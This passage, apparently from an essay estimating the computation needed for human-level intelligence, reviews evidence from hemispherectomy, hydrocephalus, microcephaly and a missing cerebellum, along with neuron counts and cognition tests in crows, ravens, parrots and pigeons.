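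In other conditions, as in the London group, ventricle size seems to be a poor guide to IQ. *A Data‐Driven Psychiatric Disorder Subtype Defined by Significant Enlarged Ventricles*, from 2026, reports on 27 psychiatric patients, none selected for hydrocephalus, whose ventricles were on average more than four standard deviations larger than normal. Twenty-two had an average IQ of 100, and the other five, whom the researchers had classified as cognitively impaired, averaged 76. The two groups' ventricles were almost the same size.

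Among the 15 children with milder hydrocephalus, verbal scores had a standard deviation of 19 points. The civil servant's verbal score of 84 would have been ordinary in this group, and his performance score of 70 would have been near the bottom. Lorber's student, with a reported verbal IQ of 140, would have been about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one person in a hundred would be expected to score that high, even in a group with much less severe hydrocephalus than he reportedly had.

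## People with one hemisphere, no cerebellum or a very small brain

Nobody knows how many neurons the French civil servant had lost, but a person without one cerebral hemisphere has lost about 8 billion of the cortex's usual 16 billion. Surgeons perform hemispherectomies mostly on children with severe epilepsy that starts on one side of the brain and doesn't respond to drugs. In this operation, they either remove a hemisphere or leave much of it in place but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. Either way, the cortex on that side can no longer help the person think.

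### IQ after hemispherectomy

*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) is a follow-up study of people who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. It groups the patients by the cause of their seizures: Rasmussen syndrome, a rare inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, usually in a previously healthy child; cortical dysplasia, in which the cortex forms abnormally before birth; and vascular problems, which were strokes or malformed blood vessels.

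The table adds two smaller groups. Paul (2026), in *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy*, presented preliminary results for 35 people aged 9 to 41. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults, three who had lost the right hemisphere and one who had lost the left. The table shows only the three who had lost the right hemisphere, all of whom had finished high school.

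| Group | People | Average IQ after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Pulsifer and colleagues, cortical dysplasia | 27 | 37 |
| Pulsifer and colleagues, Rasmussen syndrome | 37 | 73 |
| Pulsifer and colleagues, vascular | 7 | 78 |
| Paul, left hemisphere lost | 20 | 63 |
| Paul, right hemisphere lost | 15 | 81 |
| Kliemann and colleagues, right hemisphere lost | 3 | 94 |

Most of these averages are far below 100, and Paul's would probably be lower if the sample had included people who can't speak. Van Schooneveld and Braun's *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood* describes outcomes ranging from profound disability to low-normal cognition and a fairly independent life.

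Few people manage entirely without help after a hemispherectomy. In a 2013 study by Moosa and colleagues, which Gwern cites, the families of 115 patients answered questions an average of about six years after surgery. Most patients could walk unaided (83%) and had satisfactory speech (70%), but only 42% of those over six could read satisfactorily. Only five of 81 school-age patients attended a mainstream school without assistance, and only five of 24 adults had paid work. *Hemispherectomy in 184 children*, which seems to be an earlier report on the same patients, reports that 16% read at the level expected for their age.

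Medical reports of "normal" intelligence after the operation can also use a low threshold. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen’s encephalitis*, a 2026 review, describes six patients who recovered a normal verbal IQ, which it defines as a score above 70, a level that about 98% of people exceed.

### Why these results are hard to interpret

The low scores don't show what losing half the cortex would do to a healthy person. In Pulsifer and colleagues' study, children with dysplasia averaged 36 IQ points lower than children with Rasmussen syndrome, though both groups had lost a hemisphere. Dysplasia often affects the other hemisphere too, and these children's seizures had nearly always begun before their first birthday. The children with Rasmussen syndrome had typically developed normally until about age six.

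Seizures also do harm of their own. In Moosa and colleagues' study, people whose seizures returned after surgery did worse at walking, speaking and reading, and had more behavioural problems. In Pulsifer and colleagues' study, dysplasia patients who still had seizures averaged an IQ of 29, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Part of that gap may exist because the most abnormal brains are the most likely to keep having seizures.

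Comparing people before and after the operation seems to avoid these problems, and the change is usually small. Of the 53 patients Pulsifer and colleagues tested at both times, 34 had IQs that changed by less than 15 points, 11 had IQs that fell by at least 15 points, and eight had IQs that rose by at least 15. *Clinical outcomes of hemispherectomy for epilepsy in childhood and adolescence* (Devlin and colleagues, 2003) followed 33 children for one to eight years after treatment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It found no significant cognitive decline or loss of language, and four children improved significantly. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Performing Hemispherectomy in Adulthood Doesn't Compromise Seizure Freedom Rates*, 17 of the 19 adults tested stayed the same or improved.

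These comparisons mislead in the opposite direction. By the time surgeons operate, the hemisphere they remove may contribute little and may be disrupting the healthy one. John Hawks, the anthropologist who criticised Lorber's claims, pointed out that removing tissue damaged by several seizures a day isn't necessarily much of a loss. Many of the children in Devlin and colleagues' series also had serious developmental delays before surgery, so they had less ability to lose. A steady IQ therefore shows that the operation did little further harm, but not that 8 billion healthy neurons are unnecessary.

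### The highest scores

One clear exception matters more than the averages for determining what human-level intelligence needs. At least one report describes above-average intelligence after hemispherectomy, although Gwern writes that there are none. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man whose left hemisphere had been removed when he was five. He finished college and went on to graduate school, and 21 years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 126.

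Pulsifer and colleagues' series probably contains another IQ score above 100. Its two patients with vascular damage on the left had an average IQ of 93.5 and a standard deviation of 20.5, which implies scores of about 79 and 108. In *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, a 2023 series of 23 patients, two had completed university and held driving licences, though nobody had measured their IQs. Six others were too cognitively impaired to take part in ordinary social life.

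Removing a hemisphere doesn't seem to erase half of a person's memories either. Nahm and colleagues consider this a serious puzzle but found no published study that dealt with it directly. John Freeman, one of the doctors in the Johns Hopkins study, suggested that both hemispheres store the same memories. If he is right, some of the cortex holds duplicate memories that a machine could leave out.

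### Losing a hemisphere without epilepsy

A girl born without a left hemisphere provides better evidence because she never had seizures. An artery supplying that side of her brain had closed before birth. In *Language development and brain reorganization in a child*, Asaridou, Demir-Lira and colleagues (2020) followed her from 14 months to 14 years and compared her with 64 typical children from the Chicago area.

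Her vocabulary was extremely small at first, but it was in the average range on a standard test by age four and a half. During her school years she scored mostly in the average range on grammar, reading comprehension, spatial tasks and non-verbal reasoning. She was well above average at arithmetic, repeating strings of digits and reading unfamiliar words aloud. Asaridou and colleagues found no sign that language had crowded out the spatial abilities usually associated with the right hemisphere.

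Her right hand was weak, though, and she couldn't see in the right half of her visual field. Her vocabulary was in the bottom quarter of the Chicago children's in 13 of 16 comparisons. Her younger brother did better than she did at vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension, so she might have scored higher with a whole brain. She also had years of therapy and a mother with a graduate degree.

Her remaining hemisphere had a volume of 547 ml, about 9% more than the average hemisphere in the comparison group. At normal neuron density, it would contain just under 9 billion cortical neurons. But two of the fibre tracts used for language were unusually large, so some of the extra volume was white matter, and 8 billion may be closer.

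Only about ten people with this condition, hemihydranencephaly, appear in the medical literature. Of seven earlier cases with cognitive assessments, three showed no delay. Nahm and colleagues mention a 36-year-old man who worked in a security department and had normal language, although nearly all of his left hemisphere was missing. Doctors discovered this only when he complained of a headache. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a 2013 review, argues that such people give a clearer picture of what one hemisphere can do than patients who had the other surgically removed or disconnected, because their remaining hemisphere never exchanged signals with another after birth. But doctors may be more likely to write up people who do surprisingly well.

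Adults can also lose a healthy hemisphere suddenly. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Three years later he returned to part-time work as a graphic designer. At 45 he spoke fluently, walked fairly well and scored 26 out of 30 on a common cognitive screening test. Most of his other results were in the low-normal range, but he had trouble recognising incomplete pictures.

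This case avoids the problem of a hemisphere that was already diseased, but it doesn't test whether half a cortex can acquire an adult's abilities, because the man had learned to talk, read and design with a whole brain. The girl's case is stronger evidence on that question, since she learned everything with one hemisphere. The man's tests were also fairly easy, and Fisher and colleagues didn't report an IQ.

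The remaining hemisphere can't always take over all the functions of the missing one. Smith and Young (2026), in *Growing up without a right hemisphere*, tested a boy at ages six and ten. Surgeons had removed his right hemisphere when he was six months old. Despite years without seizures, he remained impaired on visual and spatial tasks. *Does the isolated left hemisphere show plasticity for visuo-spatial functions*, apparently about the same boy at six, reports average language and verbal ability. *Is a lone right hemisphere enough?* describes a boy who lost his left hemisphere early. His language network was laid out much like a normal left-sided one, but his reading remained abnormal. Eight billion neurons may therefore be enough for some of a person's abilities but not for others.

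### Living without a cerebellum

In 2014 Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had no cerebellum. She went to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where the cerebellum should have been. She had learned to walk only at about seven, and her speech had been hard to understand until about six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she understood what people said to her, and she was married with a daughter. Yu and colleagues judged her impairments to be mild to moderate.

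The cerebellum normally contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so this woman had lived with about a fifth of the usual number. A forecaster who assumed that every neuron does the same amount of computation would have expected her to be far more disabled than someone missing a hemisphere.

Children with hydranencephaly have almost no cerebral hemispheres, usually because something destroyed them before birth, but they often have an intact cerebellum and brainstem. They may seem normal for the first few months, but then prove to be profoundly disabled, and many die within a few years. Gwern cites a report of a boy who turned his head towards sounds and music but needed a feeding tube. Nahm and colleagues point out that some of these children are more aware of their surroundings than doctors would expect, perhaps because of the brainstem and surviving scraps of cortex. No child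 with hydranencephaly is known to have developed near-normal intelligence.

The table shows roughly how many neurons each group would have if the rest of the brain were normal.

| What is missing | Neurons left in the brain | Neurons left in the cortex | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 17 billion | 16 billion | Mild to moderate impairments in Yu and colleagues' patient |
| One hemisphere | 78 billion | 8 billion | Profound disability to above-average verbal IQ |
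| Both hemispheres | 70 billion | Almost none | Profound disability |

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. The woman with 17 billion neurons could talk and raise a child, while children with 70 billion can't learn to speak. The number in the cortex fits these cases much better, which supports using the cortex's 16 billion neurons rather than the whole brain's 86 billion in arguments about reasoning and language.

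The comparison doesn't prove that the *number* of cortical neurons is what matters, because the cortex and cerebellum also have different wiring and do different work. It also doesn't show that the cerebellum contributes nothing to thought. The woman had not gone to school, and her case is too limited to show what a capable adult could do without a cerebellum.

### Small brains and normal IQs

People with unusually small brains can provide a different kind of evidence, because they may have all the usual parts. Doctors diagnose microcephaly when someone's head circumference is more than two standard deviations below average for their age and sex, although some use a stricter limit of three. Many people with microcephaly have an intellectual disability, but many don't.

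In 1977 the paediatrician Clifford Sells published measurements of 1,006 pupils in ordinary classrooms. The 1.9% whose heads were small enough to count as microcephalic had an average IQ of 99.5, compared with 105 for the other pupils. The sample left out children whose disabilities kept them out of ordinary classes.

John Skoyles, a researcher on brain evolution, cited people with small brains in a 1999 argument about why human brains grew. He observed that some people have a normal IQ and a brain no larger than that of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species. He also cited Daniel Lyon, a watchman who died in 1907 with a brain about half the usual weight. People who knew Lyon thought he had ordinary intelligence, though he never took an IQ test. Large brains make birth dangerous and use a lot of energy, so Skoyles concluded that they must have given our ancestors some benefit that IQ tests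 don't measure. He proposed that this benefit was the capacity for expertise, meaning skill that takes years of practice.

If Skoyles is right, a normal IQ is weak evidence that a small brain can do everything a larger one can, because human-level ability includes skills that take years to learn, such as writing complex software and reviewing scientific papers. Sells's findings offer a little support for this view, since pupils with small heads did worse on school achievement tests than their nearly normal IQs would suggest. But nobody has shown directly that people with small, healthy brains have trouble becoming experts.

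Skoyles's argument also has a gap, because larger brains could still raise IQ on average even though a few people with small brains have normal IQs. Evolution can favour a small average advantage over thousands of generations despite many exceptions.

### Brain size and test scores in healthy people

People with larger brains do score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. Gwern cites three large studies of this link. In one, Nave and colleagues compared brain size on scans with scores on a short reasoning test for more than 13,000 people in UK Biobank, a health research project. They found a correlation of about 0.2 after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and height. Cox and colleagues combined several tests from the same project to measure general intelligence more reliably, and found a correlation of about 0.28.

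A correlation like this could arise because wealthier families provide better food and better schools. One way to check is to compare siblings, who share most of their upbringing. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. James Lee and colleagues compared siblings in a sample of 1,022 people and found a within-family correlation of 0.18, after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. They found almost the same correlation, 0.19, using head circumference in another 2,698 people. Differences between families therefore can't explain the whole effect, and a larger brain probably raises scores somewhat.

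The effect is small. To predict an IQ from brain size, multiply the correlation by how many standard deviations the brain is from average, then by 15, the standard deviation of IQ. For a brain two standard deviations below average:

0.2 × (−2) × 15 = −6 points

The predicted IQ is 94, or about 92 using Cox and colleagues' correlation. Sells's pupils had a gap of 5.5 points, very close to the predicted gap, although the samples and measurements differed.

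A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation in scores, so the IQs of people with brains of exactly this size would still have a standard deviation of about 14.7. Most would score between 65 and 123, and about a third would score above 100. A normal IQ in someone with microcephaly is therefore not anomalous, and it doesn't refute the claim that brain size affects intelligence.

The same line can't reliably be extended to half a brain. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so half a brain is about five standard deviations below normal, and the formula predicts a loss of 15 points. The resulting IQ of 85 isn't far from the average for Paul's patients who had lost the right hemisphere, but the formula also predicts an IQ of 70 for a person with no brain at all.

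The line fails because Nave and colleagues measured it among volunteers with ordinary brains, nearly all within two or three standard deviations of average. Very small heads often have different causes, such as infections, genetic disorders or injuries that also damage the brain in other ways. Helen Dolk's 1991 analysis of a large American study compared children's head sizes at age one with their IQs at seven. Among children whose heads were two to three standard deviations below average, about one in ten had an IQ of 70 or less. Among those with even smaller heads, about half did, although a correlation of 0.2 predicts fewer than one in ten.

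Half a brain also differs in structure from a small one. A healthy brain that is 20% smaller than average has two hemispheres and all the usual regions, whereas hemispherectomy removes entire regions and the connections between the two sides. Neither hemispherectomy nor normal variation in brain size shows the effect of neuron number alone. Among the five brains Roberto Lent studied, the lightest had more neurons than the heaviest, so brain size may affect test scores partly through something other than neuron number, such as the amount of white matter.

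### How far the number of cortical neurons can fall

About 8 billion cortical neurons, half the usual number, seem to be enough for ordinary ability in some people. The girl studied by Asaridou and colleagues had broadly average scores, and Smith and Sugar's patient did well enough to attend graduate school. The three adults in Kliemann and colleagues' study who had lost the right hemisphere had a mean IQ only slightly below normal. Most people who have lost a hemisphere do worse than this, but epilepsy and damage to the remaining hemisphere could explain much of the difference.

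Everyday language, schoolwork and many jobs therefore need at most about half the neurons of a normal human cortex. If computation is proportional to the number of cortical neurons, Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s falls to 5 × 10^14. There is less evidence that 8 billion neurons can support the full range of a capable adult's abilities, since many people with one hemisphere have lasting trouble with spatial tasks or reading.

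Nobody has documented ordinary adult ability in a person known to have far fewer than 8 billion cortical neurons. Ordinary ability must disappear somewhere between that number and the almost complete absence of cortex in hydranencephaly, but these cases don't show where. Halving the number again might do much more harm than the first halving. The two hemispheres are near mirror images, so a person who loses one may still have a version of most regions in the other, but would have no spare for regions then lost from the remaining hemisphere.

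## Crows and parrots: complex problem solving with few neurons

Crows and parrots solve problems that psychologists designed for apes, using less than a quarter as many neurons as the cortex of one human hemisphere. Birds have a pallium, the forebrain region that includes the cortex in mammals. Its neurons form clusters in birds instead of layers, but it does work similar to that of the cortex.

### Neuron counts in 28 species

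*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species, from the zebra finch to the emu. The counts were made by dissolving brain tissue, the same method that gave the human total of 86 billion. Songbirds, which include the crow family, had 0.14 to 2.17 billion neurons in the whole brain, and parrots had 0.23 to 3.14 billion. On average, these brains held twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) mistakenly gives these whole-brain ranges as counts for the pallium alone.

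These birds also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. The share is 55 to 61% in parrots and songbirds, compared with about 19% in primates, according to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017). According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, while mammals have 0.26.

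| Animal | Neurons in the pallium or cortex | Share of the human number |
|---|---|---|
| Carrion crow | 0.67 billion | 4% |
| Raven | 1.2 billion | 7% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 1.9 billion | 12% |
| Macaque monkey | under 1.9 billion | under 12% |
| Chimpanzee | 7.4 billion | 45% |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 100% |

The crow figure is twice the 336 million neurons that Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) counted in one hemisphere, in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*. The raven and chimpanzee figures come from Güntürkün and colleagues, and the chimpanzee figure appears to be based on one hemisphere of a single animal. Güntürkün and colleagues also report that a macaw has 27 times as many pallial neurons as a pigeon and a raven 17 times as many, which gives the macaw about 1.9 billion. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning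 to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that the macaw has more forebrain neurons than the macaque, although its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

### Ravens that save a tool for later

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens would pick up an object because they would need it later. Wild ravens hide food for future meals, but critics had argued that this might be a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on tool use and trading with people, which ravens don't normally do.

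Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, the ravens had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size would release food from a box. They also handled objects that didn't release it. The next day, the researchers showed them the box with food in it but gave them no stone, then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, each raven could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The researchers brought the box back 15 minutes later.

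The trading task was similar. The ravens first had 35 trials of exchanging a bottle cap for food. Then someone who had never traded with them offered the tray. The trading partner appeared later, in a place the birds couldn't see when they chose.

Later tests lengthened the wait to 17 hours or added a small food reward to the tray, so that a raven had to give up the food to take the stone or bottle cap. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object.

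| Test | Stone | Bottle cap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17-hour wait | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15-minute wait, with food on the tray | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| Almost no wait, with food on the tray | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ravens didn't always use what they chose. In the 15-minute test they chose the stone and then used it in about 79% of trials, and they traded 78% of the bottle caps they picked. One female discovered in her ninth trial how to open the box without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests. When a tray held food but no useful object, the ravens took the food every time.

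Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as well as apes. Their ravens did at least as well as apes had in earlier tool experiments, and better than orangutans, bonobos and especially chimpanzees had in trading experiments.

### Planning or learned value

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) offers a simpler explanation. A raven might choose the stone because training had made the stone itself attractive, without imagining the future. Similarly, after a dog trainer's clicker has been followed by food enough times, an animal will work just to hear the click.

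Lind simulated this with a learning rule that updates the value of an object or situation after each experience:

Δw = α(u + w′ − w)

In this equation, w is the learned value of the current object or situation, u and w′ are the inborn and learned values of whatever comes next, and α sets the speed of learning. Food has a high inborn value. The box gains value because food follows it, and some of that value passes back to the stone because the box follows the stone. The useless objects never lead to food, so their value stays low. A simulated raven offered the tray will then usually take the stone, however long the wait. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in the results from the ravens and from an earlier experiment with orangutans and bonobos.

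Kabadayi and Osvath had anticipated some of this. They pointed out that the ravens chose correctly in all eight of their first trials, before they could have formed a habit. They also argued that if the ravens were simply attracted to the stone, they should have chosen it equally often whatever the wait, but they chose it more often when the wait was shorter.

Neither argument rules out Lind's explanation. The ravens had already learned to get food with the stone or bottle cap before their first trial. The test with almost no wait also came last, so by then the ravens had practiced more and the objects should have gained more value.

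This dispute matters more for claims about animal minds than for estimates of computation. Ravens match apes on these tests whichever side is right, because Lind's explanation covers both. But if simple learning is enough to pass, the tests may require little of what an ape's 7 billion cortical neurons can do. Lind doesn't regard associative learning as weak, and points out that AI programs based on similar principles have beaten human champions at Go.

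### Ravens and apes on the same tests

A single task can happen to suit one species. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this problem by giving ravens a broad set of tests first developed for apes and young children. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, 12 and 16 months old, though one stopped cooperating during the second round. Pika and colleagues compared the ravens' scores with existing results from chimpanzees and orangutans.

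The ravens answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. In one task, the experimenter hid a peanut in one of two cups, shook the empty cup, which made no sound, and lifted the other without shaking it. To choose correctly, the raven had to work out that the silent cup was empty. In another task, the raven chose between two piles of food with different numbers of pieces. The spatial tasks included tracking food under one of three cups while the experimenter swapped the cups. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and finding food that someone was pointing at.

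Ravens did about as well as the apes on quantities and on the tasks labelled "theory of mind", slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse on the spatial tasks. Their scores hardly changed between four and 16 months of age. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food, which could have distracted them in the spatial tasks.

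Pika and colleagues tested only eight birds, so finding no clear difference from apes is weak evidence that the species are equal. Some of the labels also name broader abilities than the tasks test. For example, they note that following someone's gaze isn't the same as having a theory of mind.

A more serious problem is that the tests don't separate species very well. When another team gave them to four species of parrot, the parrots performed at chance in every area. Pika and colleagues think the parrots may have done worse than their ravens because the ravens worked with the two people who had raised them, whereas the parrots worked with a larger group who hadn't. If handling can make that much difference, we can't infer much about what a brain can do from a low score.

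High scores are also hard to interpret. In an earlier study, macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most of the same tests, and chimpanzees beat macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many cortical neurons as macaques. If that difference has little effect on scores, a raven scoring as well as an ape doesn't show that its 1.2 billion neurons are enough for everything an ape can do.

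### Crows that count calls and spot odd shapes

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2024) tested an ability closer to mathematics in *Crows "count" the number of self-generated vocalizations*. They trained three carrion crows to call one to four times, depending on which coloured numeral they saw or which sound they heard. Each crow then pecked a key on the screen to show it had finished, and got food only if the number of calls was right.

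All three crows did better than the chance level of 14% for every number, with both kinds of cue. Their mistakes were usually one call too many or too few, and were more common with larger numbers. The crows also seemed to plan the sequence in advance. They took longer to begin when they had more calls to make, and a computer program could predict the total from the sound of the first call with about 55% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. When a crow made the wrong number of calls, its first call usually still matched the number requested, so it had apparently started correctly and then lost track.

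Liao, Ilmanen and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Menzerath’s law in crows and humans during cued vocal ‘counting’*, gave people the same task, mainly to compare the timing of their calls with that of the crows. In pilot tests people made no mistakes with one to four calls, so the researchers extended the range to eight for the 26 participants. People needed only spoken instructions, while the crows needed months of training. Liao and colleagues think the crows used an approximate sense of number, which becomes less precise as numbers grow, whereas people counted with symbols. The crow experiment shows good control over a small number of calls, but doesn't show that crows understand numbers as people do.

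Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, tested how two male crows see shapes. Six shapes appeared on a screen, and the crow had to peck the one that differed. The crows trained with easier sets, such as a crescent among stars, and then saw sets of four-sided shapes for the first time, in which the odd one out had one corner moved. Random pecking would be right 16.7% of the time, but the two crows scored 48% and 57% over their first 60 trials with these shapes. From the start of testing, they did better when the other shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry.

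Baboons had failed to show this effect in an earlier study, which led some researchers to suggest that only humans have a feeling for regular shapes. The crows' success is good evidence against that idea, but it isn't good evidence that crows are better at geometry than baboons. Schmidbauer and colleagues made the odd shape easier to spot by moving its corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% in the baboon study. Their crows also had to pass a stricter training test. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* describes the evidence on other primates as scarce.

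### Pigeons pass some of the same tests

Pigeons make it harder to argue that these tasks need as many neurons as a raven has, let alone an ape. A pigeon has only about 80 million pallial neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues compared pigeons with primates and crows on five kinds of task that researchers had run in very similar ways, and pigeons matched primates on three.

Researchers trained monkeys to order pictures by whether they showed one, two, three or four items. The monkeys could then correctly order pictures with up to nine items. Pigeons learned to do the same and were just as accurate with the new numbers, though they needed many more training trials. Pigeons also remembered sets of coloured squares about as well as monkeys, and learned to tell written four-letter words from nonsense strings.

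Pigeons fell short on the other two tasks. Doves, which are close relatives of pigeons, could find hidden food but couldn't track it through a series of hidden moves, as apes and crows can. Pigeons can learn to peck at a mark on their body that they can see only in a mirror, but they don't use mirrors for anything else. Magpies, which belong to the crow family, may respond to such a mark without training. In one experiment, two of five magpies scratched off a coloured sticker below their beak when they had a mirror. Critics suggested that the birds had felt the sticker rather than seen it. Güntürkün and colleagues reply that the magpies wore stickers in every trial but removed them only when the sticker was brightly coloured and a mirror was present.

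From these comparisons, Güntürkün and colleagues concluded that neuron number is a poor guide to whether an animal can eventually do a task, but a better guide to how quickly it learns and how easily it applies a rule to something new. Pigeons take longer to learn difficult tasks and need more examples to grasp an abstract rule. This account is plausible but rests on only five kinds of task. It suggests that pass-or-fail tests miss much of what extra neurons contribute. That matters for human-level intelligence, because capable adults constantly have to learn new things and apply old knowledge to unfamiliar problems.

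### Brain volume and neuron number

Neuron counts in birds show that brain volume is a poor measure of the neurons available for thinking. A rook's brain is about the same size as a marmoset's but has more than three times as many pallial neurons. This strengthens the case against judging a person with hydrocephalus by how much of their skull is filled with fluid.

It is much less clear that ape-like ability needs fewer neurons than apes have. A raven has about a sixth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee and matches it on several tests. But pigeons pass some of these tests with far fewer neurons than ravens, and monkeys do nearly as well as apes on many of them, so the tests may be too easy to show what the chimpanzee's additional 6 billion neurons do. We can conclude only that about 1 billion neurons are enough for some abilities that people once thought only apes had.

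None of these abilities comes close to human language or science. Apes did about as well as children aged two and a half on the physical part of the test battery, and worse on the social part, so a raven that matches an ape on these tests is still far from a capable adult. If computation is proportional to the number of neurons in the pallium or cortex, Carlsmith's human estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s implies about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a raven, slightly less than Byrnes's gaming card can perform. But this estimate is for a raven's abilities, and nobody has shown that the same amount of computation could support a person's.

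### How birds fit so many neurons into a small head

Flight limits how heavy an animal's brain can be, and bird neurons are small and tightly packed. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the 2016 count, told Vanderbilt University that most bird neurons stay small and connect to near neighbours, while only a few grow large enough to make long connections. Signals therefore travel shorter distances, and the commentary *Bird brains* suggests that this may make bird brains faster.

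Bird neurons also seem to need little energy. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured how much glucose pigeons' brains use, and estimated that a pigeon neuron needs about a third as much as an average mammal neuron. Earlier, AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) had suggested that small neurons in birds probably use about as much energy as large ones in the same part of the brain, as they do in mammals. In that case, a brain densely packed with neurons could need a lot of energy.

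These features explain how a small head can hold and feed a billion neurons, but not how a billion neurons could do the work of 7 billion. Faster signals might help, and so might having a larger share of the neurons in the right places. Ströckens and colleagues investigated the second possibility by counting neurons in different parts of the pallium. They focused mainly on two associative areas, the mesopallium and nidopallium, which combine information and have little direct contact with the senses or muscles. They compared three members of the crow family with chickens, pigeons and ostriches, using four birds of each species.

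| One hemisphere | Mass of the pallium | Pallial neurons | Neurons in the two associative areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.3 g | 40 million | 31 million |
| Ostrich | 7.5 g | 208 million | 124 million |
| Carrion crow | 2.1 g | 336 million | 272 million |
| Rook | 2.1 g | 409 million | 330 million |

The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird, but the crow has more than twice as many associative neurons. Ströckens and colleagues argue that this absolute number helps explain why crows are clever. The proportion of pallial neurons that are associative can't be the explanation, because it is about four-fifths in both crows and pigeons.

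The evidence is suggestive but limited. Of the three crow species, only the rook had significantly more pallial neurons in total than the ostrich. Ostriches aren't known for clever behaviour, but that doesn't mean they have failed the tests that crows passed. In Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*, Erich Jarvis, a neurobiologist who wasn't involved in the 2016 count, said researchers still had to prove that densely packed neurons directly affect intelligence.

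### Testing neuron number across species

AI Impacts asked whether animals with more neurons behave more intelligently even when their brains are organised differently. It chose two birds and two monkeys, matched by the number of neurons in the whole brain.

| | Bird | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

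The researchers collected published observations of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where they could, removed details that would identify the animals as birds or monkeys. Then 83 people, most of them apparently recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk, judged how much intelligence each behaviour seemed to require. They also rated how relevant each area of behaviour was to intelligence, and AI Impacts used those ratings to weight the scores.

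Overall, people judged the macaw and squirrel monkey more intelligent than the grey parrot and owl monkey, mainly because the descriptions of the first pair included a lot of tool use. People didn't consistently rate birds above monkeys or monkeys above birds.

This is weak evidence that neuron number predicts intelligence. AI Impacts admits that the survey falls far below the standard of a proper intelligence test. It defends the approach on the grounds that people can judge each other's intelligence moderately well (their ratings correlate with test scores at 0.3 to 0.6), but judging an unfamiliar animal from a written description is a different task. The result also depends heavily on tool use, which is easier for animals with certain body types and more noticeable to observers than many other skills.

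The animals were matched by whole-brain neurons, but birds keep a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, so each bird probably had more pallial neurons than the monkey it was matched with. If pallial neurons mattered most, people should have rated the birds higher, but they didn't. The survey may have been too crude to detect the difference, or a bird's pallial neuron may contribute less than a monkey's cortical neuron.

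The African elephant is a clearer case against using the whole-brain total, because nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum. The total ranks it far above people, while its 5.6 billion cortical neurons place it between the macaw and the chimpanzee, which is much more believable.

Pilot whales are a problem even for comparisons based on cortical neurons alone. Mortensen and colleagues reported about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Pakkenberg, who worked on the whale study, had also found far lower numbers in people, so the counting method doesn't explain the gap.

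Pilot whales show no sign of having anything like human science, or a language as flexible as ours. They are hard to test on tasks designed for apes or people, so their abilities may be greater than they appear. But if the count is right, having as many cortical neurons as a person isn't enough for human-level intelligence.

That doesn't contradict the premise that human-level intelligence *needs* about that many neurons. Refuting it would require finding human abilities in a brain with far fewer neurons, and no bird has abilities close to ours. The whale weakens the premise's main support, the trend across species. That trend holds fairly well among primates, and observers also report more new foods and feeding methods in bird species with more pallial neurons. But neuron counts aren't enough to compare animals as different as crows, whales and people, because they leave out too much about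 how the neurons connect and what they do.

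## The computation that AI systems of 2026 use

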